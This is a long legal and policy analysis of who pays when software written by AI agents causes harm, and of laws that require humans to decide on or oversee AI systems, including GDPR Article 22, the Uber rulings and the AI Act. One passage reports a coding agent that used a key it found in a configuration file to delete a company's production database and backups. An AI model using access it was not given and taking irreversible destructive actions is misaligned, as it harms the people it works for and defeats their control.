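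Several of these documents are standard terms for individuals, and a large company would normally buy under commercial terms or negotiate its own, so the $100 cap is weak evidence of what a big seller could recover. Treude's broader and more useful finding is that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user directed it. This is partly fair, because the seller knows that its product guards private files and the provider may not know this. It is less fair when the fault comes from a weakness in the model that only the provider could have found.

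In April 2026, a US federal appeals court removed a court-appointed lawyer from a case and denied him his fee after he admitted that an AI research tool had invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) note in *When the Tool Breaks* that the tool's maker, Thomson Reuters, had advertised its reliability but was not named in any proceeding. The client, who had done nothing wrong, had to continue with a different lawyer.

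### Air Canada's chatbot

A company cannot easily escape liability by blaming its AI system. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to another page on the site, which said that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel. The airline refused to refund the difference.

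Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, observing that the airline was in effect treating part of its own website as a separate legal entity. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

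*Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement that a customer relied on, whereas nobody at the photo service relied on a statement from the faulty code. The tribunal based its decision on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. But the defence that the machine acted on its own is unlikely to do much better elsewhere. According to *Agent Liability and Insurance*, California's AB 316 has barred that defence since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. A seller there can still argue that it took reasonable care.

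No court appears to have decided yet who pays when software that AI agents wrote and nobody read harms a customer. Plenty of incidents could lead to such disputes. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* describes one from April 2026, when a coding agent at the small software firm PocketOS ran into a login problem, found a key in a configuration file, and used it to delete the company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds. Many such disputes will probably end in settlements, which set no precedent.

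### Software as a product

Under strict product liability, a person injured by an exploding kettle has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This rule suits unread code well because a court can judge the software by what it did, without considering how the seller made it.

American courts have often treated software as a service, to which strict liability doesn't apply, but some are changing their approach. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that one court let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed by treating its language model as a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that whether software counts as a product in such cases depends on where the harm comes from, and that defects in an app,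 a website or code can be product defects. A fault in the login code seems to qualify. But American product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property, so most of the photo service's American users would still recover little.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) puts the German users in a stronger position because it expressly makes software a product. It applies to products that reach the market, or first go into use, after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day outside both the old law and the new. The EU corrected it in May.

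A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. A break-in does not always mean the software is defective, since the intruder may have stolen a valid password. But people are surely entitled to expect access-control software to refuse an account that its customer has closed.

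The seller could not then rely on its disclaimers against an injured person, or reduce its liability because the intruder committed a crime. If it controlled the updates, it also could not escape liability by arguing that the fault arrived in an update after the sale. A user's own carelessness can reduce the compensation.

The seller's one remaining defence is to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect while the software was under its control. What its staff knew is irrelevant. Anyone could have found this fault in a minute by closing a test account and trying to log in, so the defence fails. It would also fail for many subtler faults, including some that a careful manager could not fairly be blamed for missing.

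### Proving a defect in code nobody has read

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard for a user in Munich who has never seen the seller's code. Under the directive, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the seller doesn't comply, the court presumes the software was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she alleges is likely. The seller can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

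This burden is reasonable for a company that understands its product, but it could be heavy for one that doesn't. A court can order the seller to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If no employee has read the login code, the seller will have to ask an agent to explain it and hope the explanation holds up when the other side's expert questions it. The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the seller has, so a company that deletes its agents' logs has less to hand over, but it also has less evidence to rebut a presumption.

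### Who can claim, and for what

The directive compensates only natural persons and only certain kinds of damage, which leads to some odd results:

| Who was harmed | What happened | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in Munich | The intruder deleted her only copies of family photographs | Yes, for destroyed private data |
| A man in Berlin | The intruder blackmailed him, and a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder | Yes, for medically recognised harm to psychological health |
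| His neighbour | The intruder copied her photographs but did nothing else with them | Probably not, though data protection law may help |
| A wedding photographer | The intruder deleted his work for clients | No, because he used the data professionally |
| The photo service | It was closed for four days | No, because it is a company |

Even the woman in Munich may receive little. The directive covers her financial losses, such as the cost of trying to recover the files, but leaves compensation for non-financial losses to national law, and German law generally provides none for sentimental value. She does benefit from the removal of the old €500 deductible for property damage, which Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

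If the photo service compensates its users, it may be able to take over their claims and seek that money from the seller. Whether it can recover its own $3 million still depends on the contract.

The AI provider's position is less clear. If its model runs inside the access-control software, for instance to decide whether a login looks suspicious, the model is a component, and its provider is liable alongside the seller if a defect in the model makes the product defective. A coding agent that only wrote the software is more like a tool the seller used. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, notes that the German government's bill covered AI systems and cloud software but not bare source code, and a coding agent delivers source code. A claimant could still argue that the agent itself was a defective product that caused the break-in, but she would have to show that it was less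 safe than people can expect a coding agent to be. She has little reason to try while the seller can pay.

### A deadline that many countries are missing

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to have ready by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

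Germany has since finished implementing the directive through a new act, which Nicolas (2026) describes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria had only a draft on 4 December, and Januschewsky found no sign of a government bill in parliament. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so a user in Austria might have to rely on the old law until parliament acts, or sue the state for being late.

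The countries may also differ on some points. Reed Smith notes that Finland will still exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for nearly everything except genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also propose an easier test for claimants who struggle with technical complexity, but it is uncertain whether the directive permits this.

It can also be unclear which law applies, a problem that affects software more than physical products such as kettles. The old law still governs products that were on the market before 9 December 2026. If the seller launched its product in 2025 and its agents have since replaced every line, it could argue that this is still the same product. Under the directive's general test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee,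 and also changes or increases the danger. A change that made login faster might not meet that test, even though it let the intruder in.

The AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped the photo service more because it would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules in October, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. The AI Act mostly regulates companies' conduct and does not provide compensation for a business's losses.

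### Whether existing law can handle such software

The Stanford commentary argues that "existing legal frameworks assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work." It identifies gaps in liability, disclosure and contract, and concludes that no regulatory framework addresses software factories.

Strict liability doesn't depend on that assumption. The woman in Munich doesn't need to know whether an engineer, an agent or nobody looked at the login code, and the seller gains nothing by proving that somebody did. One question in the commentary is whether the engineers, the AI provider or the company that sold the product would be liable. Under the directive, the company is liable to her, so Stanford is wrong on this point, at least about Europe.

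It is more convincing about the harms that strict liability doesn't cover, which include most of the money lost in this example. Who pays for the photo service's $3 million loss depends on negligence rules based on what careful people do and on contracts written for a different way of making software.

There is also a disclosure gap. A seller asked how it made its software might truthfully answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against replicas, and the scores were high enough. Stanford points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient score and no procurement checklist covers whether the writing and testing agents share blind spots. European law requires some disclosure, but mostly after something has gone wrong. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that since 11 September makers of digital products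 have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. The photo service would not learn from either notice, before it signed the contract, that nobody had read the code.

### What the directors owe

The photo service might prefer to sue the people who decided that nobody should read the code. Directors are not usually liable for their company's wrongs, but a director who personally took part in one can be. Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company itself. Shareholders can enforce that duty on the company's behalf, but any money they win normally goes to the company. This would help the photo service and its users only if the seller could not otherwise pay them.

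Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system can't sit on the board. Directors' duty to monitor their company comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a settlement over a healthcare company's illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting problems, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In both cases shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

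Shareholders rarely win, but the duty has some force. In 2019 the same court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and did not regularly discuss it, although it is one of the most important risks for an ice cream company. Two years later a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim about aircraft safety against Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

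A shareholder lawsuit over SolarWinds, a maker of network software, set a less encouraging precedent. Attackers hid malicious code in the company's updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The shareholders complained that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack became public in 2020. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022, finding poor oversight but not bad faith.

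Suppose the access-control company's board has an agent read every incident report and customer complaint, and send the directors a page on the most serious risks each month. This would probably satisfy the directors' duty, because Delaware law requires them to make a good-faith effort to learn about central risks but does not require human beings to collect the information. An agent that reads every complaint may well do better than a committee that meets four times a year.

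The directors still have to read the page and act on it. If it warns three times that closed accounts remain active and they do nothing, they are consciously ignoring the system they set up. But if the agent wrongly files those complaints as duplicates, the directors never learn of the problem and are probably not liable. The duty therefore does little about faulty monitoring, though the directors might be liable if they knew the agent had already missed two incidents and still relied on it alone.

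A separate rule protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The part about experts refers to a "person", and an AI system is not a person. The AI system's monthly page might count as a company record, but the board would be safer if an officer checked the page and presented it. The officer would need to know enough to answer the directors' questions.

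### How insurers treat AI

Someone who wins a judgment can collect only what the seller is able to pay, and a company with a handful of engineers may have little apart from its insurance. Insurers have started to withdraw from AI risks. *Agent Liability and Insurance* reports that in January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording is the basis for about 82% of American property and casualty policies, released three optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. By April several large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, had filed to use the clauses, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of the filings.

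The article's conclusion that a company's existing insurance "almost certainly" does not cover harm from code that agents wrote is too strong. Insurers have to add the exclusions to a policy before they apply, and general liability insurance was never the main protection against a client's financial losses. For those, the seller would turn first to its insurance for professional errors. The exclusions could matter a great deal for the man in Berlin, whose illness is closer to the kind of injury that general policies cover.

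An insurer might also argue that the seller deliberately took this risk. General policies usually cover accidents, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* describes a ruling that harm from Meta's design choices was not accidental because Meta made those choices intentionally. By the same reasoning, a written rule against human review could put the break-in outside the policy. But the law firm calls the ruling narrow, and most courts accept that an intentional act can have accidental results.

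Specialist insurers are filling some of the gap. Testudo, a startup that launched in January 2026, offers companies that use generative AI up to $9.25 million each, including legal costs, which is about three times the photo service's loss. But the seller's other customers run the same login code, so an intruder who finds the fault at one can try the rest. If 20 customers each lost $3 million, they would lose $60 million together. The liability caps in their contracts would limit what the seller owes them to a total of $1.2 million, which makes the seller easier to insure but leaves its customers with nearly all of the loss. A customer like the photo service would do better to buy its own insurance, and to ask before signing whether the seller's policy excludes software written by AI.

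## Laws that require a human to decide or oversee

Some laws try to keep a person in charge before harm happens, whereas compensation and insurance deal with it afterward. These laws work in three ways. A law can reserve a decision for a person, so that a machine may advise but not decide. It can require that a person oversee a system and be able to overrule it. Or it can name someone who answers for a function, no matter how much of the work other people or machines do. At the online shop, this might mean that a manager decides whether to dismiss a developer, someone supervises the AI system that scores developers' work, and the head of payments answers for the payment system.

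### Decisions that software may not make alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, according to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the person should be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

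A dismissal is clearly the kind of decision that Article 22 of the GDPR covers. The article doesn't cover merging the payment retry, because a merge is a decision about code, even if the code later charges thousands of customers twice. Article 22 therefore limits the use of AI in place of managers but hardly restricts its use in place of code reviewers.

The word "solely" lets a company avoid the rule by adding a person to the process. Courts in Amsterdam had to decide how much that person must do. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers said that software had dismissed them. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber replied that its software only flagged cases, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed permanently. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful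 human intervention".

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It issued three linked judgments, one on dismissals and two on drivers' access to the data that Uber and a rival, Ola, held on them. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that Uber's human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

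Three of the four dismissed drivers won. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* adds that Uber had not made the employees' qualifications and knowledge clear. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible enough.

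The court wanted evidence of what the people did, and a procedure with two names on it was not enough. A software company's usual approval records would not meet this standard. An interview shows that a person took part, but it is an imperfect test because a company employee could listen to a driver and then do whatever the software had recommended. The dismissal at Andon Market would probably have passed in Europe because people made the final decision, though a court might also have asked whether anyone had heard the dismissed employee's side.

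### The explanation that goes with the decision

The court also ordered the companies to explain their automated decisions, and rejected their argument that trade secrets justified giving no explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) reports that the companies must tell drivers which factors the software considered and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision.

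But the court limited this right to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it. He prefers the view of the Austrian regulator, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a real human reviewer escapes both the ban and the duty to explain the algorithm. The reviewer may be able to explain the decision, but only if she understands the score she relied on.

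The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A credit score can itself be an automated decision, the court held, if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the formal choice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes from this that a company could follow all the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. It also warns that an outsider can almost never prove whether a human really made a decision, which is a good reason to make the company prove it, as the Amsterdam court did.

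Enforcement has been slow, but the penalties have been large. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million in a case involving other drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved when Uber temporarily closed accounts over suspected fraud, or closed them temporarily or permanently over low ratings.

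Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber denies ever automating permanent account closures and plans to appeal. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Companies often get such fines reduced, but this one is the second-largest so far under the GDPR and indicates how much a company could be fined for letting an AI agent dismiss people in Europe. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

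Britain, where most of the drivers who won in Amsterdam worked, has instead loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 generally allows decisions made solely by software, with safeguards for the people affected, and keeps the restriction only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the minister can define what counts as meaningful human involvement, and that critics think the Act encourages companies to involve people only for show.

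### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get work through an app, such as drivers and couriers, removes some of the doubt about what "solely" means. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account or to end the contract. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

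The directive also protects the people who oversee the software. They must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This is a better rule than one that only requires human review. Similar protection would have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were far behind. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft law but expected its main provisions to apply only from January 2027. Angene (2026) reports in *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* that Germany was still drafting its law in May and did not plan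 to extend the rules beyond platform work. In October, Germany's Federal Council was still passing non-binding resolutions about what the law should contain. Until national laws are in place, a courier challenging a private platform will usually have to rely on the GDPR.

### California's vetoed bill

California nearly adopted a broader rule that would have covered ordinary employers. Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as a supervisor's assessment or the worker's output. Employers would also have had to tell workers about the systems they used.

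Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about misuse but thought the bill was too broad, because its notice requirements would have applied even to harmless tools. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked first. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

The privacy agency's rules, which took effect in January 2026, cover larger businesses that use software to replace human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. These businesses must give notice, explain how the system works and, in many cases, let people opt out or appeal to a human. Businesses already using such software have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

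The rules also define when a decision counts as human. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are close to what the Amsterdam court looked for in Uber's files, but companies can read them beforehand. A reviewer who has 400 cases a day and approves them all would fail the second requirement, though somebody would have to check to detect the failure.

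### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act does not generally stop an AI system from making a decision. For the systems it classes as high-risk, it requires instead that people can oversee them effectively. The text of the rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which lists five things that the system's provider must make possible for the overseer. Suppose the online shop buys an AI system that assigns tasks to developers based on their past work and recommends who should get a warning:

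| What the overseer must be able to do | What that might take at the shop |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it counts merged changes but not hours spent helping colleagues |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Judge some cases before seeing its recommendation |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a low score means poor work or just few changes |
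| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Cancel a warning without asking the team that bought the system |
| Intervene or bring it safely to a stop | Switch it off and still be able to assign this week's work |

The last row is easy to underestimate. A stop button is of little use if nobody remembers how to do the job without the machine. When Luna went offline at Andon Market, for example, the staff could not even sell a mug.

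The provider has to build these means of oversight into the system or tell the customer how to set them up. The customer then has to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, and support them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act leans too heavily on providers. A provider can display an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but it cannot give the overseer fewer cases or more time.

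The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers in one case, when a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another bodily feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

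### Whether software development is covered

According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the eight listed areas include biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Ordinary software development is not one of them, so an agent that writes or reviews the shop's payment code would not normally need an overseer under Article 14, however many customers the code affects.

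Critical infrastructure, including some digital infrastructure, is also on the list, but the European Commission interprets this narrowly in its draft guidelines. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an AI system counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage or people from physical harm. A system used for cybersecurity does not qualify on that basis. An AI reviewer that looks for security holes in a data centre's software would probably not be covered, but a system that controls the cooling to prevent a fire might be.

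McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the employment category is broad under the draft guidelines, covering AI used for promotion and dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers, and for assigning tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits. The company model that Dorsey and Botha want for Block could fall under it if used in these ways in Europe. So could an AI code reviewer, if a company used its findings in developers' appraisals. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt, but a company does not get the exemption just because a human manager signs the result.

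The AI Act does not guarantee that a human will read the code of important software. Somewhat oddly, from December 2027 the shop will need a trained overseer for the AI system that decides which developer gets the payment task, but not for the agents that write, review and merge the payment code. There is some logic to this, because the Act is mainly meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a double charge usually threatens none of them. Customers have to rely on product liability, consumer law and payment rules instead.

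### Named persons in British finance

British financial regulation assigns responsibility to named senior managers, regardless of who read the code. After the 2008 crisis, regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, who could say that the failures had happened several levels below them or that a committee had made the decision. Since 2016 the senior managers regime has required banks to state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and the regulator must first approve each manager. The regime has since spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It covers the online shop's bank but not the shop itself, which is not a financial firm.

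A regulator can penalise a senior manager if three things are true:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it or stop it.

The regulator has to prove all three. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the plan before the regime began.

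Managers may delegate work, but their conduct rules require them to take reasonable steps to delegate it to an appropriate person and to oversee that person effectively. An AI system is not a person, so a bank would be unwise to treat an agent as the delegate. It is safer to treat the engineer who uses the agents as the delegate, and then ask whether that engineer can actually control the agents.

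TSB's failed computer migration shows how the test applies to software. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new platform, which a sister company, Sabis, had built and was to run. The platform failed badly, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised Sabis properly, and had relied on assurances about Sabis's readiness without enough evidence. The regulator did not expect him to have written or read the code.

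An AI reviewer's report that every test has passed is the same kind of assurance. The manager who planted 300 faults to find out what her reviewer missed would have a good answer for the regulator, unlike the one who never asked what the tests covered. The regime therefore suits AI-written software better than a rule that somebody must approve each change, because it holds managers responsible for how well they delegate. Its weakness is that "reasonable" has no settled meaning for such software yet. In January 2026 a committee of the House of Commons asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

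### Signing the accounts in America

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders said they had not known what was in their own accounts. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. The certificate states that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate risks up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the violation was wilful.

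No chief executive can check millions of transactions, so the officers also take responsibility for the system that checks other people's work. They certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that these controls bring important information to them, that they have recently evaluated the controls, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

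The Act affects code review more than its subject suggests, because a software error such as counting a refund twice can make the revenue in the accounts wrong. Auditors therefore commonly look at how a company changes its financial software, and often want proof that somebody other than the author approved each change. The Act does not require the approver to be human. But a company that wants agents to approve these changes will have to persuade its auditors, who may be harder to convince than its engineers, that this works.

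The criminal penalty is weaker than it looks because it depends on what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the new rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

Another part of the Act applies regardless of what the officers knew. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the two officers can lose their bonuses and profits from selling shares over the following year. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the regulator did not accuse him of taking part in the fraud. Under a similar rule for AI-written software, an executive could lose a bonus after a serious failure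 without proof of what they had understood. This would give executives a reason to understand the software, but it would also punish some who had been careful.

### Green's objection to human oversight

All of these laws depend on a person being able to do the job they describe. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found little evidence that people can. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

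Green argues that people usually cannot provide the protection these policies promise. Police officers in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that estimates whether a defendant is dangerous, but they tend to do so to detain people it recommended releasing, and more often to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

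His second argument is that the rules let institutions make an algorithm look acceptable when it is too unreliable to use alone. Adding a human who cannot correct the algorithm leaves it just as unreliable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any decision. The overseer can also become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief's own department had chosen a system that he admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

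Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. They would test people and the algorithm together, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring them. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could begin. Green does not want to remove the humans and let algorithms run alone, but he accepts that for routine decisions that need little discretion, an algorithm that has proved reliable could do most of the work, and that too much human involvement might make the results worse.

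A company could run the same kind of test on its code reviewers. Suppose it gives them 200 changes that the AI reviewer has approved, 20 of which contain planted faults, and they reject 40. If they rejected four of the 20 faulty changes and 36 of the 180 sound ones, they rejected a fifth of each group and did no better than picking changes at random. If they rejected 14 faulty changes and 26 sound ones, the reviewers are worth keeping. They overruled the AI 40 times in both cases, so that count can't distinguish the two, although some official guidance treats frequent overruling as a sign that oversight is real.

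### What defenders of oversight can answer

The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, so a system that people can't oversee this way is unlawful even if someone is assigned to watch it. This is the best reply to the criticism that the Act legitimises systems nobody can supervise. It also improves on the rules that Green criticises most, which a company can satisfy by assigning any human. But Article 14 does not require anyone to test the overseer and the system together, so a provider may be able to comply by supplying a manual, a warning and a stop button.

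Others think overseers can do better than the experiments suggest. Jauhiainen (2025), in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews earlier research, argues that people oversee AI more carefully if they have to answer for the result. This agrees with the 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the same concern about lost skill as Bainbridge, and proposes that the law require overseers to show they can override the system and to practice regularly without it. The paper accepts most of Green's argument and proposes a similar remedy.

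Green's evidence is also mixed. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he says it is an open question whether better oversight would help. Most of his examples also concern predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime, whereas a code reviewer can often test a suspicion immediately.

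Human decision-makers can also hear a person's explanation, a benefit that accuracy tests don't measure. A driver who loses her income over a detour can tell someone with authority that the road was closed, and that person has to listen and reply. She may reasonably want that even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. This is a strong argument for requiring a human to decide dismissals. It is a much weaker argument for requiring a human to approve every change to a program, because the customers affected by the change are not there to be heard. That requirement is worth having only if the approver catches faults that the machines miss.
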